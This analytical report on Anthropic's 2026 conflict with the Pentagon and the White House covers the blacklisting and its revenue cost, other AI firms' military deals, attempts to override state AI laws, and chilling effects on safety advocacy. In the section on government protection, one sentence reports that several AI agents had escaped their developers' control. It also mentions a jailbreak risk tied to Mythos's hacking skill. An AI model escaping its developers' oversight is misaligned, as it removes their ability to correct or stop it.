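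Anthropic moved closer to one of the White House's policy aims, overriding state laws. A federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. Anthropic had fought the administration's attempt to override state laws in 2025, but even then Amodei preferred a single federal standard, which the draft would have supplied. The bill therefore looks more like a continuation of his earlier position than a concession.

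Amodei continued to speak publicly, putting forward more policy proposals on November 30, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. By then, GSA had agreed on its new discount with Anthropic, and the Pentagon's remaining designation was still in force in late November.

### Need, division and access

Contact resumed because the government needed Anthropic's technology. Bessent could hardly protect banks from Mythos without dealing with its developer. That need also helps explain the September invitation, since Trump wanted to win the AI race and Anthropic was one of the few companies leading it. By June, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, which made it hard to leave out of any meeting about the industry.

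But the government's need for Anthropic doesn't fully explain these changes. The Pentagon held out longest even though the military had relied heavily on Claude, although its May agreements with other companies had given it alternatives by the time of the dinner. Need also doesn't explain the June controls, unless that need includes fear. Officials restricted Anthropic's models because of the same hacking skill that had led them to seek out the company.

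Disagreement among officials could explain why the administration often treated Anthropic warmly and coldly at the same time. Lutnick and Michael contradicted each other within a day. GSA sold Claude to civilian agencies at a discount while the Pentagon was removing it. But officials did not divide neatly into friends and enemies of the company. Lutnick had imposed the export controls, his department then lifted them, and by September he sounded friendlier than Michael. Officials' positions seem to have depended more on their responsibilities than on any settled view of Anthropic.

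Personal access best explains how quickly relations changed. Jassy's conversation with Bessent led to export controls within about a day. Trump invited Amodei after seeing his rivals at a state dinner. Curi thought Amodei's poor communication with the administration had hurt the company before. The people who wrote hostile briefs for Trump clearly believed a document given to him could undo months of other officials' work, and Anthropic's hiring suggests that the company agreed.

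Good relations with Trump seem to have protected executives from attacks over what they said, but had much less effect on policy. Two days after the dinner, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth. Altman and Musk were on better terms with him than Amodei was, and they could not get him to support a slowdown either.

### Can usefulness replace conformity?

By the end of November, Anthropic had not accepted the all-lawful-uses term, dropped its lawsuits or stopped warning about AI, yet its chief executive had dined with the president and civilian agencies could buy its models. This counts against the claim that the government supports only companies that conform, though an obscure company that behaved the same way would probably not have been invited to dinner.

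Being useful to the government is insecure protection, though. It lasts only while rivals cannot supply something similar, and the Pentagon had found other suppliers within three months of the dispute. Anthropic's usefulness also depends on a capability that frightens the officials who want it, so another jailbreak could bring back export controls. A company that accepts the government's terms at least has a signed contract, whereas Anthropic had an accord without clear enforcement and the goodwill of a president whose advisers were still receiving arguments for withdrawing it.

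## What did losing government favour cost Anthropic?

Losing government favour cost Anthropic only a small part of its revenue. When the company sued in March 2026, it expected to lose more than $150 million a year in Pentagon business. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from all customers was almost $17 billion. Its executives had also warned that it could lose billions in business from nervous private customers. No loss on that scale is visible in its accounts, but Anthropic was growing so fast that one could have gone unnoticed. A smaller developer that relied more on government customers might not have survived.

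### Government work

The Pentagon's July 2025 award was worth up to $200 million over two years, so it could have brought in about $100 million a year at most. That figure excludes revenue from the Pentagon's use of Claude through partners such as Palantir. In a court filing, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said he expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of continuing contracts) from existing and expected Pentagon deals, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*.

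Civilian agencies were paying much less, since they got Claude for $1 through OneGov. They also dropped it quickly. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California said that the government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. Within about a week, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access and the Department of Homeland Security had told staff to set up firewall blocks.

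The larger loss was probably future sales. Ramasamy said that annualised public sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic expected more than $500 million from these customers in 2026 and multiple billions within five years. He warned that the $500 million could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defence contractors also cut ties.

Some agencies resumed working with Anthropic or never fully stopped. Lin cited news reports from April that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. But Anthropic gave national security customers some of its software security help for free, so renewed contact did not necessarily bring in much money.

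The Pentagon itself took longer than planned to remove Claude. The March 5 memo allowed 180 days, until September 1. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to a Pentagon post quoted by Fortune (2026). Hegseth boasted that week that he had thrown the company out "forever", but the removal was still under way in late September. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing military data.

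A court victory would not necessarily bring this business back. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and by June the department had promised never again to depend on a single AI provider. Claude was once reportedly the only frontier model available for this work, but Anthropic would now have to share it with competitors even under a friendlier defence secretary.

### Customers who paused or left

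Hegseth's ban on contractors had no legal effect, but customers had to decide how to respond before the government admitted that. On March 5, Amodei assured them that the designation left the "vast majority" unaffected. Four days later, his executives told a court that the company might lose billions. Both statements could be true, because customers' fear of the designation extended beyond its narrow legal reach.

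Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described several cases in his filing:

- A partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which ended more than $100 million in expected revenue.
- Negotiations with financial institutions, worth about $180 million together, ran into trouble.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million and blamed the Pentagon "situation".

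These add up to about $300 million, but most of that was revenue Anthropic hoped to earn and did not have under contract. The Food and Drug Administration has no military role, so the first case shows that the damage spread beyond defence.

More than 100 business customers also told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts, even though those companies had no part in the dispute.

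Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, made the largest estimate. He thought the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon, and "multiple billions of dollars" across the whole business in 2026.

Rao's estimate deserves some weight because he made it in a federal court filing, though Anthropic was seeking emergency relief and had reason to stress the harm. He was also forecasting what would happen if the government's measures stood, but Lin blocked the broadest of them seventeen days later and wrote in August that her injunction had limited the immediate effects. His forecast was therefore never properly tested, and Anthropic's later growth does not show that he was exaggerating.

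### The surge in sign-ups

Anthropic also gained customers from the dispute. On February 28, the day after Trump's order, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store, according to an article on the site of Lightsource, a software vendor. Metz and Jenkins reported "unprecedented demand" from consumers in the days after the Pentagon announced the designation, and interpreted it as support for the company's stand.

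Anthropic would have needed about 625,000 new subscribers at $20 a month to replace the $150 million a year in lost Pentagon revenue. That is plausible for the most downloaded app in the country, so the publicity may have covered the loss, although downloads of a free app do not show how many people paid.

The dispute explains much less of the company's later growth. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) noted that most third-quarter revenue came from customers who pay according to how much text and data the models process, with a smaller share from subscriptions. Claude Code was already one of the company's fastest-growing products.

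### The loss as a share of revenue

Anthropic's annual run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. MarketWatch put third-quarter revenue at $16.95 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate.

| Possible loss | Amount a year | Share of run rate, end of 2025 | Share of third-quarter rate, 2026 |
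|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon award, if fully spent | $100 million | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Pentagon revenue that Ramasamy expected to lose | $150 million | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| All public sector revenue expected for 2026 | $500 million | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Rao's "multiple billions", taken as $2 billion | $2 billion | 22% | 3% |

At the start of the year, losing every government customer would have hurt Anthropic, but the company could have absorbed it. Losing $2 billion from private customers would have been serious then, but by autumn $2 billion was only about eleven days' revenue.

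The true shares may be a little higher because, according to Futurum Group, Anthropic reports some revenue gross, which makes its total look larger than those of rivals that report net.

The last column also makes the government loss look too small, because it compares a forecast from March with revenue from the autumn. Without the dispute, sales to agencies would probably have grown too. If they had stayed at 5.6% of the total, they would now be worth about $3.8 billion a year. That assumption is generous, since the $500 million was a target for 2026, not what agencies were paying at the end of 2025. Still, the business Anthropic lost could easily have become several times larger than the contracts it had in February.

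The June export controls may have cost Anthropic as much as losing the Pentagon award did. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in sales in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day. If it lost 6% of its sales during the eighteen days when its best models were unavailable, the controls cost it nearly $100 million.

### Investors and the share listing

1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with the president's son Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic because of the dispute. Other investors raised concerns with the company, and Rao warned that it might have to pay more to raise money. On March 5, Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that the designation was a "nightmare situation" for Anthropic and that businesses would pause projects.

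The conflict with the administration did not deter investors for long. In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, higher than OpenAI's. 1789 Capital's withdrawal shows that investors close to the president's family wanted to avoid Anthropic, but the company had no trouble raising the money elsewhere. Even if 1789 Capital had been planning to invest $900 million, that would have been less than 2% of the round.

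The dispute did not stop Anthropic from seeking a stock market listing either. It filed confidentially at the start of June, a week before OpenAI did. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, followed on October 26. A week later, MarketWatch wrote that the listing could come by the end of November.

Anthropic had to describe the dispute to potential investors in its IPO filing. The filing warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’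 over AI safety*).

Companies have good reason to list every possible risk, because shareholders can sue over what a filing leaves out. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages and includes threats to humanity, so its warning about the Pentagon is weak evidence of expected damage. The mention of customers' demands is more informative, because it describes a way Anthropic could lose money without losing a contract. A bank that insists on the right to leave if the government acts again is a less secure source of revenue, even if it keeps paying the same price.

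The $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported in its filing for the first half of 2026 had little to do with the dispute. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment caused by the rapid rise in the company's value, according to an article quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). The operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, growth slowed and Anthropic returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). MarketWatch blamed the company's computing bill.

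Legal costs were almost certainly small by comparison. If the lawsuits had cost Anthropic $30 million by autumn, it would have earned that back in about four hours at its third-quarter rate. The value of the executives' time is harder to estimate. Amodei, who was running a company with more than 300,000 business customers, spent part of the winter negotiating over one customer's contract.

### Why growth does not show that the blacklisting was harmless

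Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, up roughly 1,200% from a year earlier. The blacklisting could still have done harm, but measuring it would require knowing how much Anthropic would have earned in 2026 without the dispute, which nobody can observe.

If the dispute cost Anthropic $3 billion in those nine months, in line with Rao's warning, revenue without the dispute would have been $36.24 billion, and growth would have been about 1,300% instead of 1,200%. Both growth rates are extraordinary, so an outsider could not tell from either that $3 billion was missing. Losing 8% of revenue would be noticeable at a company growing at 5% a year.

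The true cost could also be lower than estimated. The publicity may have brought in more business than the blacklisting drove away. And if Anthropic was short of computing power, it may have sold other customers the capacity that a nervous contractor gave up, at little or no loss.

A better test would compare Anthropic's customers that have Pentagon contracts with similar customers that don't, for example among manufacturers. If spending grew at the same pace in both groups before February and then slowed only among the contractors, the gap would be a fair estimate of the spending Anthropic lost from them. Anthropic has the billing records to do this. The estimate would still miss customers who never signed up, and any spending lost to fear that affected both groups equally.

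### Could a smaller developer have survived?

The danger to a developer depends on its customers as well as its size. A small company that sells only to consumers has no government revenue to lose. But many young companies start with a few large customers, and a federal agency can easily be one of them.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented chatbot supplier, has trained its own model and earns $60 million a year: $24 million from federal agencies, $12 million from defence contractors and $24 million from other businesses. Larkfield refuses the all-lawful-uses term and receives the same treatment as Anthropic. It loses all its federal revenue and, using Rao's range, between half and all of its revenue from contractors. Even if every other customer stays, it loses $30 million to $36 million, or 50% to 60% of its revenue. By comparison, the $500 million that Anthropic expected from the public sector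 in 2026 equalled about 6% of its revenue run rate at the end of 2025.

If Larkfield spends $60 million a year and has $20 million in the bank, it runs out of money in seven or eight months. Lin gave her final judgment six months after Trump's order, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic a month after that. An early injunction like Lin's could save Larkfield only if agencies started buying again, which a judge cannot make them do. Larkfield could try to raise money in the meantime, but investors might not overlook a political fight as they did for Anthropic, which had more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year (PitchBook, 2026).

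Losing suppliers could be a more immediate threat than losing customers, because a developer without computing power cannot serve any customers. Developers rent much of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have forbidden these companies to rent it to Anthropic. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had a strong reason to ask its lawyers whether the ban was valid. A cloud provider with no stake in Larkfield might have dropped it to be safe.

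Small companies have one advantage, which is that the government may not bother to punish them. The Pentagon relied on Claude, and its dispute with Anthropic was national news. If Larkfield had refused the same term, officials might have bought another model, as they ordinarily would. But if they had threatened to blacklist Larkfield, its managers would have had a much stronger reason to sign than Amodei had.

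## Does government favour protect the companies that accept its terms?

Accepting the Pentagon's terms protected AI companies from federal punishment, but from little else. The Pentagon did not blacklist OpenAI, Google or xAI. But consumers boycotted OpenAI, Google's staff protested, and subscribers sued all three companies and Anthropic. The broadest protection offered, a federal override of state AI laws, would also cover Anthropic.

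### Six companies compared

The four main developers began their Pentagon work with similar deals. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract records through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for the military for up to $200 million.

In February 2026, xAI and OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-uses term, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced eight agreements for classified networks. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) listed the companies as SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. She complained that the Pentagon had disclosed little about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use".

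| Company | What officials asked | How it answered | What it received | Opposition it still met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All lawful military uses | Refused, over two limits | Blacklisting, 18 days of export controls, later a civilian deal and a dinner with Trump | Attacks by Trump's allies, the subscriber suit |
| OpenAI | All lawful military uses, few refusals by the model | Accepted, with some limits and its own filters | Classified work, a place on the Pentagon's AI platform, a civilian deal | A consumer boycott, the subscriber suit |
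| Google | Lawful uses on classified networks | Accepted in late April 2026 | The same as OpenAI | A staff letter, a union drive, the subscriber suit |
| xAI | All lawful military uses | Accepted | The same as OpenAI, plus the Justice Department's support in court | A California investigation, a campaign against federal purchases, the subscriber suit |
| Microsoft | Lawful uses on classified networks | Accepted | Classified work | Warren's questions about its contract |
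| Meta | A voluntary safety accord; no publicly known military demand | Signed the accord | A seat at the White House lunch | State lawsuits over children's use of its social networks |

The companies that accepted the government's terms did so at different times, and their contracts may differ. xAI agreed before Anthropic's final refusal, while Google signed two months after the government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's published terms contain limits, but nobody outside the Pentagon and the companies knows whether the other contracts do. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same wording, and whether he had offered any of them terms that he did not offer Anthropic. If he had, the difference between Anthropic and the others would be partly due to what the Pentagon was willing to put in writing for each company.

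The companies also sell different things. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had signed up open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft. A company that mainly rents out computing power has fewer model restrictions to give up. The Pentagon is one of many customers for Google and Microsoft. Reflection had not publicly released a model when the Pentagon approved the company, so the approval was probably worth far more to Reflection than to Google.

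The table does not include personal ties to Trump. In June 2025, Musk quarrelled with Trump over a spending bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. xAI received its Pentagon award a month later. Both the threat and its passing had little to do with anything xAI had agreed to. Senator Warren also asked whether any official had discussed Reflection's award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, but her question is not evidence that any official did.

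Finally, the table would omit any company that quietly turned the Pentagon down. Warren asked whether negotiations with any other companies had failed. If some had, and those companies suffered no consequences, Anthropic's treatment would look more like a response to its refusing in public than to its refusing at all.

### Protection from federal action

Accepting the government's terms best protected companies from the officials who had asked them to accept. No company that accepted the Pentagon's terms was designated a supply chain risk, and in June the Commerce Department restricted only Anthropic's models, although Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about models from every leading developer. OpenAI and xAI also gained access to more military users. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined the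 Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform on August 31. Even a favoured supplier could face a long wait, as Hegseth had announced more than seven months earlier that the Pentagon would take on Grok.

The May agreements were worth less to the companies than they sounded. Some of the eight companies were still finalizing the details, and the Pentagon did not reveal how much, if anything, it was paying them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He was talking about Anthropic, but the same policy makes each of the eight easier to replace, because each company that signs makes what the others sell less scarce.

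The companies do not seem to have felt secure. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described large technology companies pitching safety ideas to the White House in August to keep receiving federal contracts, after several AI agents had escaped their developers' control.

Companies that accept the government's terms have even weaker legal protection. The D.C. Circuit upheld one of Anthropic's designations as a supply chain risk, defining the term so broadly that it can include a supplier that openly limits its own product. CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, warned that the ruling also exposes other technology vendors. OpenAI is an obvious example, since it runs its own filters on the Pentagon's use of its models. Its February agreement removed Hegseth's reason to designate it, but would not take it outside the law's definition if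 he changed his mind and found its exclusion necessary for national security.

### Protection from state law and state prosecutors

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, and Vought's budget office issued a memo telling agencies how to check models for neutrality. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* (2025) covers both documents. The memo sets a condition for each company that sells to the government, while the order offers a benefit to every developer, including any that fails that condition.

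Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

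However, an executive order cannot override a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using authority from Congress, can do that. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as overridden wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that after a year of efforts to override state AI laws, none of the main ones was a statute.

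Colorado is the one place where the campaign may have changed a law, and xAI got special help there. The state passed a broad act in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls this the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law. The government argued that a company could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account, and that doing so would violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

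Colorado replaced the act on May 14, before any court had ruled. The new version mostly requires companies to tell people when AI plays a part in a decision about them. Industry had fought the original for two years and the state had already delayed it, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. The Justice Department had directly helped one company, but the change benefited every developer covered by the old act, including Anthropic, regardless of their relations with Trump.

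Bills in Congress would also treat developers alike, though some combine new duties with the override of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, deals with risk transparency and incident reporting. In November, Trahan called for a version that would let stricter state laws stand, and Democrats take over the House in January 2027.

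*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft in which Senate negotiators went further. The draft would override state laws, make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The override would help all AI companies, and officials could not withhold it from any one of them. But they could use the blocking power to put pressure on a single company, much as they used export controls against Anthropic in June.

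Federal favour has done little to protect AI companies from state prosecutors. California's attorney general began investigating xAI over Grok's sexual images of real people in January 2026, the same month that Hegseth welcomed Grok to the Pentagon. Dozens of states have been suing Meta since 2023 over harm to children on its social networks. Both the December order and the FRONTIER Act would still allow state laws that protect children, an area where prosecutors have been particularly active.

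### Protection from private lawsuits

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (the merged company that makes Grok) and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day he published it. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that this amounted to a pact among rivals to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less.

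To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs more than evidence of competitors behaving alike. The defendants can argue that they expressed an opinion about safety and that none of them promised to hold back a product. The plaintiffs can answer that the executives spoke within hours of each other, and that Altman said his company need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin the work. That remark hurts OpenAI only if "the work" meant slowing down, but Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in safety, which companies can do separately.

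Good relations with the government made no visible difference to which companies were sued. The plaintiffs sued three companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms and the one that had refused them. They left out Meta, whose chief executive had played down the danger of runaway AI, so the legal risk came from supporting a slowdown.

Trump cannot dismiss a private lawsuit. He could support an antitrust exemption for safety talks, which the plaintiffs say they would not oppose, but he has rejected the slowdown that the talks were meant to achieve. Nick Rowley, the lead lawyer opposing the companies in court, also presented himself as a defender of safety, saying that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled it.

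### Protection from customers and staff

OpenAI's Pentagon agreement set off a boycott within a day. A campaign called QuitGPT accused the company of accepting a "corrupt deal" and planned a protest at its San Francisco headquarters. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, a figure that later rose to 2.5 million. Both totals include people who only shared a message on social media. *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (FOX 13 News) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so even if all 2.5 million people had stopped using it, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its users.

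App data gives a better picture than the campaign's own count. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published figures from the research company Sensor Tower:

- US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before.
- One-star reviews rose 775% the same day.
- The number of daily US users fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but was only 2% lower than the previous week.
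- Global daily users rose 3% on Monday.

An uninstall figure without a starting number is little help in estimating how many people left. The small change from the previous week suggests that much of the weekend fall was the usual lull. The boycott was real, and many people were angry enough to write reviews, but most users stayed.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so users switching from ChatGPT to Claude affected Anthropic far more than OpenAI. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%.

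TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* reported that by May ChatGPT's market share had fallen below half for the first time, to 46.4%. ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. Gemini had reached 27.7%, helped by its place among Google's other products. Dislike of military work cannot explain much of Gemini's growth, since Google had by then made its own Pentagon deal.

On April 27, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). Google agreed to the deal that week. The letter eventually collected about a thousand signatures. Staff in Britain responded by trying to form the first union at a frontier AI developer, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*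 (2026).

Google employees had more success in 2018, when several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Someone interviewed by Fortune (2026) said the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Employees may also have had less influence by April 2026 because Google's managers had reason to fear the Pentagon more than their staff. In 2018 a company that left a Pentagon project lost only the project, but managers had since seen the government try to stop private customers from dealing with a company.

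### The race with China as an answer to critics

Officials have used the race with China mainly to argue against proposals to slow down. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, Trump replied that America was ahead and had to win. He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". Defence officials described the May agreements as a way of keeping up with geopolitical competition, according to TechSpot. Companies have used the argument too, though the clearest case comes from lobbying rather than a reply to campaigners. In March 2025, OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked the White House to override state AI laws.

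The race with China is relevant to a proposal that American companies pause alone, but it is a poor answer to most of the campaigns described above. Google's employees objected to classified work, and QuitGPT objected to autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Leading China in AI doesn't settle whether the Pentagon should buy Americans' location records.

Appeals to the AI race seem to protect a company only when it agrees with the administration about how to win. Anthropic talks about the race as much as anyone, but this gave it little protection. In the D.C. Circuit, its lawyers called it "an American company committed to U.S. national security without ties to foreign adversaries", but this did not help because the majority disregarded motive. Anthropic's support for export controls on chips had even annoyed officials.

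### What a tie to one leader is worth

The best-known attempt to measure the value of political favour is Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), which studied Indonesia under President Suharto. Fisman compared the share prices of 79 listed companies during six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours spread about the president's health. A Jakarta consulting firm had rated the companies from 1 to 5 by how heavily their business groups depended on Suharto. Each time, shares in the more dependent companies did worse than shares in the others, and the gap was wider when the rumour caused a larger fall in the overall market.

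Fisman scaled this up to match the fall of about 20% that investors expected in the whole market if Suharto suddenly died. He concluded that connections accounted for up to a quarter of the value of the best-connected companies. The design is clever because a health rumour changes how long investors expect a connection to last but has little effect on how well a company is run.

Mara Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006) covers more than 20,000 listed companies in 47 countries. She counted a company as connected if a large shareholder or top officer was a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or was close to a leading politician or party. Fewer than 3% of companies qualified, but they made up nearly 8% of total market value. Connections were more common in more corrupt countries. A company's shares rose by about 2% on average when its owner or executive entered politics,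 but did not clearly rise when a politician joined its board.

These numbers are hard to apply to the United States, where well under 1% of the companies in Faccio's sample were connected. Fisman and several colleagues later repeated his approach for companies tied to Vice President Dick Cheney and found that the ties were worth roughly nothing. But Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that shares of financial firms connected to Timothy Geithner rose by about 12% more than expected over the ten trading days after he emerged as the choice for Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. Personal connections seem to matter more when officials have wide discretion and must act quickly, as is broadly true of AI policy in 2026.

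Curi and Caputo thought a White House meeting "priceless for any company" because the administration follows Trump's moods so closely. Fisman's evidence suggests that the value of such access can be measured, and that it falls as the leader nears the end of his time in power. When Trump's term ends in January 2029, an executive's friendship with him will be worth little and could become a liability. Trump's officials have already held Anthropic's ties to the previous administration against it, objecting to its hiring of former Biden staff. Acceptance of a contract term is more durable, because the next defence secretary will inherit the contract.

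### What this means for campaigners

Anthropic's case is weak evidence that losing the government's favour makes a company easier for campaigners to influence. Anthropic set its two limits before the dispute, so campaigners did not win them. It also lost too little revenue to become dependent on supporters, and it had good reason to seek better relations with the White House. A company in this position may still need its remaining customers more, and some of them chose it for its principles. Giving in to the Pentagon after February would have disappointed many new Claude users.

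The best example of outside pressure working involves a company in the administration's favour. OpenAI added a stronger clause on surveillance to its Pentagon agreement on March 2, two days after uninstalls surged. The boycott may not have caused the change, since other critics were attacking the contract at the same time, but the revenue at stake makes its influence plausible. If 10% of the 2.5 million people QuitGPT counted had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $60 million a year, compared with an original Pentagon award worth at most $200 million in total. Public Citizen's campaign against Grok, by contrast, targeted federal buyers, who kept it. Campaigners' leverage seems to depend more on who pays a company than on how the president regards it.

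Whether pressure on a cautious company helps its less cautious rivals depends largely on what campaigners demand. If they persuade one developer to refuse a military use, the Pentagon can buy from another, and it lined up eight suppliers in about two months. The refusal may still be right, and it may delay the use or draw attention to it, but it will seldom prevent the use. Demanding that a company publish its safety tests carries less risk, because a rival gains few customers when a competitor discloses more. A law that binds every developer gives none an advantage. States have passed most of those laws, so the federal override threatens campaigners' most useful tool even though it favours no company.

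Boycotts have a related problem, because customers who leave one company usually move to a competitor, which may later do something the campaign opposes. In early March, the QuitGPT campaign recommended Claude and Google's Gemini and warned people away from Grok. Eight weeks later, Google accepted the classified work that its staff had opposed. A campaign could ask a company for a public commitment before recommending it, and say in advance that it will withdraw the recommendation if the company breaks that commitment.

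The subscriber suit also matters to campaigners who want a slowdown. If they ask four companies to agree to one among themselves, they give the next plaintiff evidence of a pact. They can avoid this by asking Congress to require the slowdown, because American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would limit competition.

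## Do political conditions change what AI developers say and do about safety?

Political conditions have changed what AI developers let the military do with their models, but they have not clearly stopped the largest developers from talking about the dangers of AI. In September 2026, six months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the heads of three rival developers publicly backed Anthropic's call to slow down. Smaller companies may have stopped talking about the dangers, which would be much harder to detect. Anthropic also weakened its main safety policy during the Pentagon dispute, though competition and cost better explain that change.

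### How punishing one company could quiet others

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech because they fear punishment. Officials can cause one without threatening anyone directly. When they publicly punish one company, managers at other companies see dissent as riskier, and some decide that a speech or a usage restriction is no longer worth it.

Suppose a Senate committee invites the chief executive of Larkfield, the invented chatbot supplier, to argue for licensing powerful models. Larkfield's managers think the testimony would be worth $1 million a year in recruits and customers' trust. Before February 2026, they see a 1% chance that the government would retaliate, which would cost the company its $24 million in federal revenue. The expected cost is $240,000, so the executive testifies. After the blacklisting, they raise their estimate of the chance to 10% and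 of the loss to $33 million, because defence contractors might leave too. The expected cost is now $3.3 million, so the executive declines.

The estimate can also fall. Anthropic won in Judge Lin's court and its revenue grew several times over, so managers at a large developer might conclude that their company could survive the same treatment. Larkfield's managers could not draw that conclusion, which suggests that any chilling effect would be strongest among small companies with government customers.

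The D.C. Circuit's September ruling rested on Anthropic's limits on Claude rather than its advocacy, so it gives managers more reason to fear restricting a product than speaking out. CCIA warned that the ruling turned the 2018 law into a "potentially coercive mechanism". If well advised, Larkfield might therefore send its executive to the Senate but delete the usage restriction.

### Why silence is hard to measure

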